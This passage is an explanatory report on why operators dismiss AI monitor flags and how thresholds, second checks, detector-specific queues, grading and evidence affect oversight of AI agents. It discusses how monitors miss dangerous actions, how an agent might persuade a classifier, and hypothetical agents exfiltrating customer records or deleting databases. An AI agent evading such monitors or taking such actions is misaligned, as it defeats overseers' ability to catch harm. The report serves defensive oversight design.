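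Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had participants work with two aids in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which ground robots searched an office building for people and bombs. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to how reliable each aid was, but the other aid biased both their trust and their reliance. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different ones. An unreliable aid can therefore sometimes increase people's trust in a reliable one, or their reliance on it, presumably because the reliable aid looks better by comparison.

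#### Making the aids look or sound different

Making aids easier to tell apart, so that people don't confuse them, has had disappointing results. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others (2018) in which half the participants identified targets with four similar drones and half with drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. Lyons and colleagues gave some of their drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities. This made no difference to the pilots either, although their trust was already component-specific.

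Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or with a voice assistant. For half the students, one assistant controlled every room. For the others, each room had its own assistant, with a different name and voice. All the assistants worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room lights failed 40% of the time while the other rooms kept working perfectly. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often students used an assistant.

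| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use in other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

The students with four voices lost trust only in the living room, as component-specific trust predicts, and Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged this. But in the group with one voice, trust in the good rooms rose by about 19 points. The researchers count this as system-wide trust because the bad room affected opinions of the others, even though it raised trust in them instead of spreading distrust. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the students were learning how good those rooms were, since they had at first given perfect lights only about 46 out of 100.

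Distrust didn't spread in the group with one voice, so the experiment can't show that separate voices stop it from spreading. It also gives little reason to expect separate voices to change behaviour. Use of the good rooms seems to have risen more with one voice, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under pressure have less freedom to decide how far to trust each part. This may help explain why the paper's results differ from those of the gauge experiments. Its students could take their time and do the whole job by hand, and nothing bad happened if they made a mistake. In many of the studies that found a pull-down effect, people had a difficult main task, a second task or a time limit. An operator with 1,000 flags to clear is also under a lot of pressure.

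### Whether people think all AI systems are alike

A faulty gauge might make someone doubt the gauge beside it. Distrust of an AI monitor might spread much further, to systems that have nothing in common with it except being called AI.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total to study whether people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms. The researchers were interested in failures like one in Arkansas, where an algorithm wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person doing government work had failed, and then judged a different algorithm or person. They generalised the failure more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

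Longoni and colleagues think distrust spreads from one AI system to others because people see AI systems as outsiders and tend to assume that outsiders are all the same. They asked 300 people to rate how much various workers and algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the workers and 1.9 for the algorithms. But government algorithms come from many contractors and agencies, so one system's failure may be of little use in predicting whether another will fail.

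Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between AI and humans in four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They offer another explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies. A company could stress how its monitors differ if people think they are all alike, but it would do better to show how each one has changed if people think monitors never learn.

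*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines a moral failure. In the first of two experiments, 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. People who read this version thought worse of the assistant and of similar assistants in general. The effect on opinions of similar assistants was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

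The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general" instead of assistants. This time, people thought worse of AIs in general after an AI assistant behaved badly, but not of humans in general after a human assistant did. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may be a fairly sensible one, though, because people know many humans and can learn little about the rest from one bad assistant. The researchers changed both the assistant's name and the size of the group, so we can't tell which mattered. The result does suggest that giving an AI its own name isn't enough to protect the reputation of other AIs.

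AI monitors usually watch other AIs. When a monitor correctly reports that an agent has copied customer records, the operator might become more suspicious of AI in general, including the monitor. None of these experiments tested that, and the operator might equally well feel grateful for the monitor.

### Opinions and actions

The research on AI as a category mostly measures opinions rather than behavior. Longoni and colleagues measured what people concluded about other systems, not whether they relied on them, because citizens usually can't choose whether an algorithm handles their case. Manoli and colleagues asked about morality, but someone can think an AI is immoral and still consider it accurate. The passenger surveys measured only stated trust.

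Opinions like these may be a poor guide to what an operator does with a flag, as Wiczorek and Manzey's trust ratings suggested. Lopez and colleagues found an effect on trust ratings but no clear effect on use. After a teammate made an obvious error, Ross's participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot. This result concerns trust in the teammate that erred, not in others, but it doesn't fit a general rule that people are harder on machines.

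*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) came closer to measuring behaviour, using a survey experiment in which people had algorithms to help with various tasks. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the bad experience lowers people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together.

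Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people the same AI partner for three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. They earned more if they did well.

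People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's started the next one about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. People who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often.

The researchers treat any carryover as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. But the AI was the same each time, and people might reasonably expect a system that is poor at grammar to be poor at other things. Part of the correlation could also come from people who give high or low numbers to everything, although the researchers tried to allow for that in the main analysis. The result applies most directly to a single monitor that looks for several kinds of problem, and it is one reason to split a monitor's flags by detector.

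Within a task, people also changed their beliefs in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose an operator's opinion of a monitor's password flags has fallen by 40 points, and about 12 of those points carry over undeservedly to its flags about deleted files. If the starting belief has as much weight as ten observations, updating by Bayes' rule would reduce the 12-point penalty to about 6 points after ten flags. An operator who updated half as fast would still have a penalty of about 9 points.

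That calculation assumes that the operator sees how each flag turned out. Participants in the experiment saw the right answer every time, even when they had ignored the AI. An operator who closes flags unread doesn't find out whether they were correct, so distrust that has spread to a good monitor can also persist uncorrected.

### When distrust is likely to spread

A lack of separate feedback is probably the most serious risk. In an experiment by Walliser and others (2016), described by Lopez and colleagues, feedback on how each part of a system had performed helped people trust the parts to different degrees, though the bad part still reduced trust in the others. Without that feedback, people would have had even less basis for telling the parts apart. Some of OpenAI's alerts give no reason, which makes this worse because the operator can't tell which kind of flag the result should count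 towards.

A little feedback could be enough to get operators to read a good monitor's flags. Suppose the operator who gave up on the old monitor after 39 false flags, with an estimated precision of 2.4%, applies that whole record to the new one. A single real flag would raise the estimate to 2/42, or 4.8%, well above their minimum. Since 63% of the new monitor's flags are real, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the first three is. A company could therefore require operators to investigate the first few flags from any new monitor and record what they find. But an operator who still pools the two records will also start reading the old monitor's flags again, and will soon see another long run of false ones.

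Novices are probably more likely than experienced users to let distrust of one monitor spread to others. Most of the evidence for this pull-down effect comes from students with under an hour's practice or from people answering online surveys, while the pilots and the people who ran the pasteurisation plant for several days showed little sign of it. The tasks also differed, so experience may not be the only reason. Experience can also do harm if it consists of months of closing bad flags, so new staff who have never seen the old monitor's record might be the best people to read the new one's flags.

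A shared name, such as "AI safety alert" at the top of every message, gives people an easy reason to group monitors together. The evidence that different names help is weak, given the results with drones and voices. A name is more likely to help if it gives the operator useful information, such as "customer data leaving the company", because they can then connect it with a particular record and loss.

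A shared display could also spread distrust, since people in the gauge experiments watched all the aids together. None of the studies above compared shared and separate displays, so a company would have to test this itself. It could put the new monitor's flags in the old queue for half its operators and in a separate queue for the other half, then compare how many of those flags each group opens. At 8 flags a week, the test would take 15 weeks to put about 60 in each queue, the same number as in the reviewer test proposed earlier.

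## Choosing the threshold and the content of each flag

Separate queues might protect a good monitor from a bad one's reputation, but they don't help anyone find the 18 real problems that the example company's old monitor flags each week among 1,000 false alarms. To help with that, the company has to change the flags: it can raise the threshold, run a second automated check before a person sees each flag, separate the flags by detector, grade them by how likely they are to be real, or add evidence that makes them quicker to check.

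### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false flags faster than real ones. The table uses the earlier bell-curve model to show one monitor at three settings. The last column shows how many real problems one operator would find in a 40-hour week by checking randomly chosen flags for half an hour each.

| False alarm rate | Flags a week | Real flags | Hours to check all | Real problems found in 40 hours |
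|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,018 | 18 | 509 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.1% | 114 | 14 | 57 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

With thirteen operators, the company should keep the lowest threshold, because they could find all 18 real cases. With one operator, it does much better at either of the higher thresholds. The best threshold for one full-time operator produces about 80 flags, which is as many as one person can check, and about 13 of them would be real. The company could get the same result by keeping the lowest threshold and having the operator read the highest-scoring flags first, which would also keep a record of the rest.

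The flags that a higher threshold removes are worse than average. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 904 flags, of which only four are real. Their precision is 0.4%, which is above the company's minimum of 0.05% but well below the operator's 2.5%. Lowering the rate further to 0.01% removes another 95 flags, but these have a precision of 5%, so even the operator would want to read them. Someone choosing a threshold should look at the precision of the flags close to it, because the overall average can be misleading.

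Asking people about almost everything works badly. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user to approve commands before running them, much like a monitor with the lowest possible threshold. Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts.

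A stricter alarm can reduce the number of problems that the person and the machine together miss. Wiczorek, Manzey and a colleague found this with 60 students in the simulated chemical plant, where 30% of containers were bad and nobody could check whether an alarm was right. One group had a lenient alarm with a precision of 43%, and another had a strict one with a precision of 69%. Both alarms were equally good at telling bad containers from good ones. By the signal detection formula, the lenient alarm would have missed about one of every 30 bad containers, and the strict one about eight. But the students with the strict alarm let fewer bad containers through, because they acted on every alarm, while most of those with the lenient alarm acted on only some.

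An AI monitor for rare misconduct may never reach 69% precision, so operators might not act on its flags as readily, even if its threshold is strict. Designers also have a personal reason to prefer a low threshold, since people may blame them if the monitor misses a problem but blame the operator if nobody reads a flag.

A strict threshold does the least harm when problems develop gradually. A patient who is getting worse will still cross a stricter threshold a little later, and an agent that tries one password after another may too. But an agent can delete a database in a single step, leaving no later chance to catch it.

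The order of changes matters too, because operators who give up on the flags in the first few weeks won't notice that they have improved. This can be a problem when a company starts cautiously and relaxes later, as is natural with a new risk. OpenAI, for example, said before releasing Astra that it would keep calibrating its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The example company could instead start by showing operators only the highest-scoring flags and silently recording the rest, then lower the threshold once operators had seen the monitor be right a few times.

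### Adding a second check before a person sees the flag

A slower second check can remove most of the false flags while losing fewer real ones. Suppose it passes 95% of the monitor's 18 real flags and 5% of its 1,000 false ones. About 17 real flags and 50 false ones remain:

precision = 17 / (17 + 50) = 25%

One operator could check all 67 in about 34 hours. If the company instead raised the threshold until 50 false flags remained, it would keep only about 12 real ones.

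This calculation depends on whether the second check can recognise the monitor's mistakes. The monitor's false flags are harmless sessions that one system has already misjudged, and another may misjudge them for the same reason. So if a vendor reports that its checker wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions, the rate for these sessions may be higher. The next table keeps the 17 real flags and varies how many false ones the second check passes.

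| Share of the monitor's false flags that pass the second check | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 25% |
| 30% | 300 | 5% |
| 90% | 900 | 1.9% |

In the last row, the company has paid for a second check and lost a real flag, but precision has hardly changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the actual errors of the system it checks, because a checker with good overall accuracy can still accept those errors at a high rate. The example company would do this by running the second check on a few hundred flags that people have already found to be false.

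#### How often automated checks make the same mistakes

Estimates of shared errors vary widely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared cheap classifiers with language models at marking work such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When one classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For another classifier, the figures were 87% and 48%.

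Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if the classifier passed its uncertain cases to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, though it saved money. Some of the shared errors may not have been errors, since the human markers often disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions.

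*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap in the errors of three leading models that checked agents' work. On average, the overlap between two models was 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If those figures are the errors both models made as a percentage of all the errors either made, one model repeated roughly 30% of another's errors. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

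Anthropic's auto mode did better still, even though its quick and slow checks use the same model, see the same information, and differ only in the final instruction. Based on the error rates given earlier, the slow check keeps about 5% of the quick check's false flags and 89% of its real ones. At those rates, the example company would have 16 real flags and 47 false ones left, again a precision of about 25%.

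These results may be compatible, because Anthropic instructs the quick check to block uncertain cases. Many of its false flags are probably uncertain cases that a model can resolve with more reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch's 96% applies to a classifier's most confident errors, which are harder to correct. A second look by the same model may therefore be enough for a monitor that flags anything doubtful, but not for one that often makes confident errors.

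Letting the classifier think for longer didn't solve every problem in auto mode either. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

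#### Using a different model or different evidence

A different model may not share the first model's errors, but it's unclear how much the difference itself helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude.

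Song counted an error as found if either reviewer noticed it, but with a second check on flags, a flag reaches the operator only if both systems report a problem. Different blind spots help remove false flags, but they can also make the second check discard a correct flag from the monitor.

It may matter more that the second check uses different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study of monitors that approve actions, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitor involved a source of evidence shared with the system being checked. If an agent works from an out-of-date list of test servers that includes a live one, and both checks use the same list, neither will catch the mistake when the agent tries to delete the live server.

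More evidence isn't always better, though. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls from auto mode's classifier, partly so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. When the company tried including them, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions.

Facts about the environment seem more useful. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The example company's second check could likewise look up who owns the server that received the customer records, instead of rereading the agent's account of the transfer.

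#### Which cases to send, and when

A second check of only the flagged sessions can't find the two bad sessions that the monitor misses each week. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes an alternative. A low-compute probe uses the model's internal activity to score every conversation, and those with scores near the median go to a model that needs more compute. Their final score is the average of the two models' scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which a probe followed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

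The median is a poor choice when problems are rare. If 20 of 100,000 sessions are bad, the median session is almost certainly harmless. The example company should send sessions that score just above or below its threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a hospital system that does something similar for sepsis. When a patient's risk score is close to the threshold, a language model reads the clinical notes, which contain evidence the score doesn't use. This reduced false alarms without running the language model on every patient.

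A slow check can also let damage happen while it runs. OpenAI's internal system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. In the earlier example, an hour's delay removed 90% of a check's benefit. To avoid this, the company could pause the agent as soon as the monitor raises a flag and call the operator only if the second check agrees. That would cause about 1,000 unnecessary pauses a week across 100,000 sessions, but few users would mind a one-minute pause.

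### Splitting one stream by detector

Suppose the example monitor contains two detectors, one for transfers of customer data and one for unusual commands. The data detector raises 30 of the 1,018 weekly flags and is right 15 times, while the command detector raises the other 988 and is right three times. Their precisions are 50% and 0.3%, a difference that the combined figure of 1.8% doesn't show.

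If the company shows the two kinds of flag separately, the operator can read the data detector's 30 flags in 15 hours and find 15 of the 18 real problems, without any improvement to either detector. That is about ten times as many as they would find by reading flags at random from the combined stream for a full week.

A single rule can produce a large share of a system's alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions at a large teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts. Much of the problem was that the system checked for drugs prescribed too far apart in time and ignored details of the individual patient. Correcting the rule for that combination could remove up to half of the alerts, but a doctor who sees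 the same "very severe" label on every alert might conclude that the whole system is useless.

Doctors' responses can differ by type of alert too. In *OntoPharma*, an evaluation of another prescribing system, doctors accepted 48.7% of 823 alerts. They accepted all nine allergy alerts but about 45% of drug interaction alerts. Nine alerts are too few to show that doctors would nearly always accept allergy alerts, since a true acceptance rate of 72% would produce nine out of nine about one time in twenty.

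The main statistical problem with splitting is small numbers. One week of flags is enough to tell the example's two detectors apart, because the plausible range for precision is about 33 to 67% for the data detector and 0.1 to 0.9% for the other. But if the company divided its 1,018 flags at random into groups of ten, about 16 groups would contain a real flag and so appear at least 10% precise. A company that searches for a good subset should test it on the following weeks' flags before telling operators to trust it.

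Splitting also leaves the company with 988 flags that hardly anyone will want to read. Checking them all would take 494 hours and cost about $16,000 for each real problem found, which is still less than the $100,000 loss each problem could cause. The company could give that detector a higher threshold of its own or send its flags through a second check. It shouldn't put the flags in a separate queue and assume someone is reading them.

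### Grading flags by likelihood

A monitor can also mark which flags are more likely to be real. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in 2014 with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. Half had an alarm with a single red light for suspect containers. The others had a graded alarm, which gave the same total number of alerts but showed red for a probable fault and amber for a possible one. Of the graded alarm's 68 alerts, 16 were red, and 14 of those were correct. In each group, only some people could check the containers.

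| | Ordinary alarm | Graded alarm, red | Graded alarm, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, no check possible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted without checking, check possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people couldn't check the alerts, those with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions because they acted on nearly all the red alerts and ignored most of the amber ones. When people could check, both groups made few mistakes, but those with the graded alarm saved time by acting on many of the red alerts without checking. People with the graded alarm also did better at their other task, whether or not they could check, and said they trusted the alarm more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count an amber alert as an error when nothing is wrong, because amber only means that something might be wrong.

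The cry-wolf effect didn't disappear, however. It moved to the amber alerts, which people ignored about two-thirds of the time when they couldn't check.

The later experiment with strict and lenient alarms also included an alarm with two grades, whose alerts were right 88% and 29% of the time, and one with three, whose alerts were right 88%, 50% and 18% of the time. Ten of the 14 students with the three-grade alarm ignored at least 90% of the lowest-grade alerts. At least half acted on nearly all of the middle-grade alerts, as if they were the highest grade. Students who did both were effectively using a strict alarm with a single threshold.

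Three grades gave better joint performance than the lenient ungraded alarm, but two grades gave no significant improvement. The strict alarm performed best. Extra grades may therefore help mainly by encouraging people to ignore weak alerts, and a designer can achieve this more simply by not showing those alerts. The result might differ if people could check the alerts, as they could in half of the 2014 experiment.

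The students ignored a grade that was right 18% of the time, and most AI monitors' lower grades will be right far less often. If the example company marked its 19 highest-scoring flags as "likely", nine would be real, but nine of the 999 flags left in the lower grade would be real too, a precision of 0.9%. An operator would probably assume the lower grade didn't need reading, and half of the real problems would go unread. It would be safer to send those flags to a second check, or to assign someone a fixed number of them to read each week.

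Hospitals more often grade alerts by severity. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, Paterno and colleagues compared drug interaction alerts at two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the one that didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and clinicians at the first may have accepted every one of these alerts because they couldn't override them.

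A more severe flag may be less likely to be real. A flag with a 0.5% chance of being real deserves more attention than one with a 50% chance if the first concerns a $100,000 loss and the second a $400 one, because the expected losses are $500 and $200. Outside artificial tests, all of OpenAI's severity 4 flags have so far been false, so a high severity grade shouldn't suggest that a flag is probably true. A monitor could show both severity and likelihood, as in "unlikely, but would expose customer records". The likelihood should be based on how often similar flags have proved real, since operators will soon learn to ignore a "likely" label that is usually wrong.

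### Giving the operator evidence for a cross-check

The students who could check an alarm in a few seconds rarely discounted it, even when nine in ten alarms were false. Including evidence in each flag might therefore keep people reading the flags, even if precision stays the same.

Users can read the findings of OpenAI's monitor when it pauses a conversation, but OpenAI gives them no detailed explanation when it ends one. This difference matters even if both kinds of flag are equally likely to be real. If the findings cut the time needed to check a flag from thirty minutes to three, the operator in the example would have reason to read flags with a precision of 1.8% that they would otherwise ignore.

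Users who get no explanation also learn less from a false flag. They can't tell whether the monitor misclassified a harmless command or detected a problem they missed, so they remember only that it stopped their work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on how users respond to the two kinds of message.

Keeping no data has privacy benefits, so some customers will accept flags without explanations. OpenAI's alerts identify the request concerned, so a customer that keeps good logs could have its own software add the relevant commands to each flag before anyone sees it, which would supply part of the missing explanation. The help page also suggests giving the end user a way to review what the agent did.

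#### Evidence or explanation

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations can lead people to follow incorrect advice from an AI. Explaining the alternative answer as well whenever the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve decisions, though it may have moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

People may do better with the evidence alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of unaided people was correct for 80.6%. But for the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

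The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as people got better at the task with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed people towards an answer made them worse at it.

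A flag can't hide the monitor's verdict in this way, because an operator who receives one already knows that the monitor found something suspicious, but it can still present the facts before the argument. For example, it might start with the fact that an agent sent a file of 41,000 customer records to an outside address after the user asked it to tidy a folder. An operator can confirm both the transfer and the request in the company's logs without trusting the monitor. Quoting the user's request is especially useful because, as auto mode's misses show, the hard part is often deciding what the user agreed to.

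Anthropic has some indirect evidence that people look more closely when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Users might have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command, so the difference doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully.

#### Confidence scores and accusations

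Adding a confidence score would be easier than collecting evidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI, but that to make better decisions, people also needed information the AI didn't have.

In a lie-detection experiment, an AI's confidence seemed to backfire. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed each of 373 people ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents. A fictitious AI rated each statement on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 54% for some participants and 89% for others. Participants rated the statements on an identical slider.

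The more confident the AI's rating was, the further people's answers were from it, especially when it rated a statement as a lie. On average, people moved 19 points from those ratings towards "truthful", but only 5 points towards "lie" when the AI rated a statement as true. Their answers were further from the less accurate AI's ratings.

Part of this effect could be arithmetic. Someone who ignores the AI and always leaves the slider in the middle is 5 points from a rating of −5 and 45 points from a rating of −45, so they seem to reject confident ratings more. That doesn't explain why accusations differ from other verdicts, because a confident "truthful" rating is just as far from the middle. When Loconte and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from the AI's, regardless of direction, the distance still grew with the AI's confidence for accusations but not for "truthful" verdicts.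 A general tendency to believe people could explain this without a dislike of confident accusations.

People's changes made the accurate AI's results much worse. Given one true statement and one lie, the AI alone would rate the true one higher about 90% of the time, but people who saw its ratings would do so only 76% of the time. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its ratings. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people were reluctant to accuse someone falsely.

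Every flag from an AI monitor is a kind of accusation, though operators may be less reluctant to accuse an agent than a person. The participants also had no money at stake, and the experiment didn't test explanations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a high confidence score would make operators dismiss a flag, but it is good reason not to assume that a score will persuade them.

The graded alarm worked better, perhaps because people had practised with it and heard a sound whenever they made a wrong decision, so they could learn what red and amber meant. A confidence score from a monitor that operators already distrust is another claim from the same source. If the company shows a score, it should also show how often flags with that score have been real, along with evidence the operator can check.

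The table matches each design choice to the failure it addresses.

| Choice | Failure it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The monitor raises more flags than operators can check | It misses more real problems |
| Second automated check | Many flags are false in ways that a closer look would reveal | It helps little if both checks make the same errors, and it takes time |
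| Separate streams for each detector | A bad detector hides a good one's record | Someone still has to deal with the bad detector's flags |
| Grades of likelihood | Operators give strong and weak flags the same attention | People ignore the lower grades, which can contain many real problems |
| Evidence in the flag | Checks take too long, or operators have only the monitor's reputation to go on | It requires keeping data, and a persuasive explanation can mislead |

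## Finding out whether real warnings are being dismissed

Better flags don't help if operators still dismiss the real ones, and a company can't discover that by counting dismissals. Suppose two operators each review the old monitor's 1,018 weekly flags, 18 of them real, and each dismisses 1,000. If one acts on all 18 real flags while the other acts on 18 false ones and dismisses every real one, both still have a dismissal rate of 98.2%.

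The company needs a different number:

share of real flags dismissed = real flags dismissed / all real flags raised

This is zero for the first operator and 100% for the second. It is hard to measure because someone has to find out which dismissed flags were real.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, prescribing the drug anyway, and reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those, or 54%. The overall rate was high because doctors also rightly ignored 340 irrelevant alerts.

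With only 28 relevant alerts, the true share could be from about 35% to 72%. The researchers also chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so doctors may have heeded the hospital's other alerts more often.

### What the logs can show

Most companies can start with timestamps, which take almost no effort to collect, and measure how long each flag waits between being raised and being opened. The slowest responses matter as much as the typical one, as they did for ward nurses.

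The time from opening a flag to closing it limits how many checks an operator could have done. An operator who closes 1,018 flags in a 40-hour week spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. If a proper check takes half an hour, that operator can't have properly checked more than 80 of them.

Some flags never get a decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, calls the share of such alerts the "uninvestigated rate". A company should count these alerts separately from dismissals, because a flag that expired over a weekend points to a staffing problem, while one that an operator closed in four seconds may point to distrust.

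Spending little time on a flag is stronger evidence that someone dismissed it than spending a long time is that they checked it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, clicks, typing and heart rate of 36 people who were programming with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect and others misread evidence of it, so their logs would have shown plenty of activity even though they missed the defect.

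Logs can also record the wrong decision. The Seoul hospital's log counted an alert as heeded if the doctor cancelled the prescription, but many doctors then entered the same prescription again. When the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, they reclassified at least 155 of the 182 alerts the log had marked as heeded. An operator might similarly stop an agent in response to a flag and restart the same task an hour later, so the company should check what happened after the stop.

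#### Dismissal rates by detector and by operator

If operators dismiss a larger share of flags than the share that are false, they must be dismissing some real ones. The data detector in the earlier example raises 30 flags a week, of which 15 are real. If operators dismiss 27 of them, at least 12 of the dismissed flags must be real, because only 15 are false. This check is almost useless for the command detector, where 985 of 988 flags are false, because operators would have to dismiss more than 985 before it showed that any were real. It works best for a company's most precise detectors, which are also the ones where distrust spreading from a bad detector would do the most damage.

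Comparing operators is fair only if they get similar flags, so the company should assign flags at random. Even then, it can't tell from a high dismissal rate who is making mistakes. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these warnings in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. Reviewers judged 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate, but the share was only slightly lower among prescribers who overrode most often.

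#### When inaction counts as a false alarm

Software companies often judge a warning by how users respond to it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an account of programs that scan code for faults, defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer took no positive action, even if the fault was real. Google allows up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives. Developers can also click "Not useful" on a warning, and if they do this too often, Google disables the tool until its author improves it.

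Counting every warning that people don't act on as a false positive is sensible for minor warnings, since a correct warning that nobody understands fixes nothing. But it would be dangerous for a monitor that looks for rare misconduct. If operators stopped reading the flags, the effective false positive rate would be 100%, and the company would conclude that the monitor never found anything, even if some of its flags were correct.

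Users can be wrong when they report a warning as false. At Google, one check warned developers who had passed the wrong number of arguments to a formatting function. About once a week, someone reported that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers had used others. Google's team rewrote the message to mention this, and the reports stopped.

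*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, gives further reasons not to assume that an ignored warning was false. Developers at Amazon usually remove a password from their code when a tool points it out, because that is easy. They are much slower to replace a weak encryption method, since other software may depend on it. They may also fix the problem later, in a separate change. The paper also reports that developers at Facebook fixed about 20% of one tool's findings when they received them outside code review and over 70% when they received them during it, though the findings were no more accurate.

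### Re-reviewing dismissed flags

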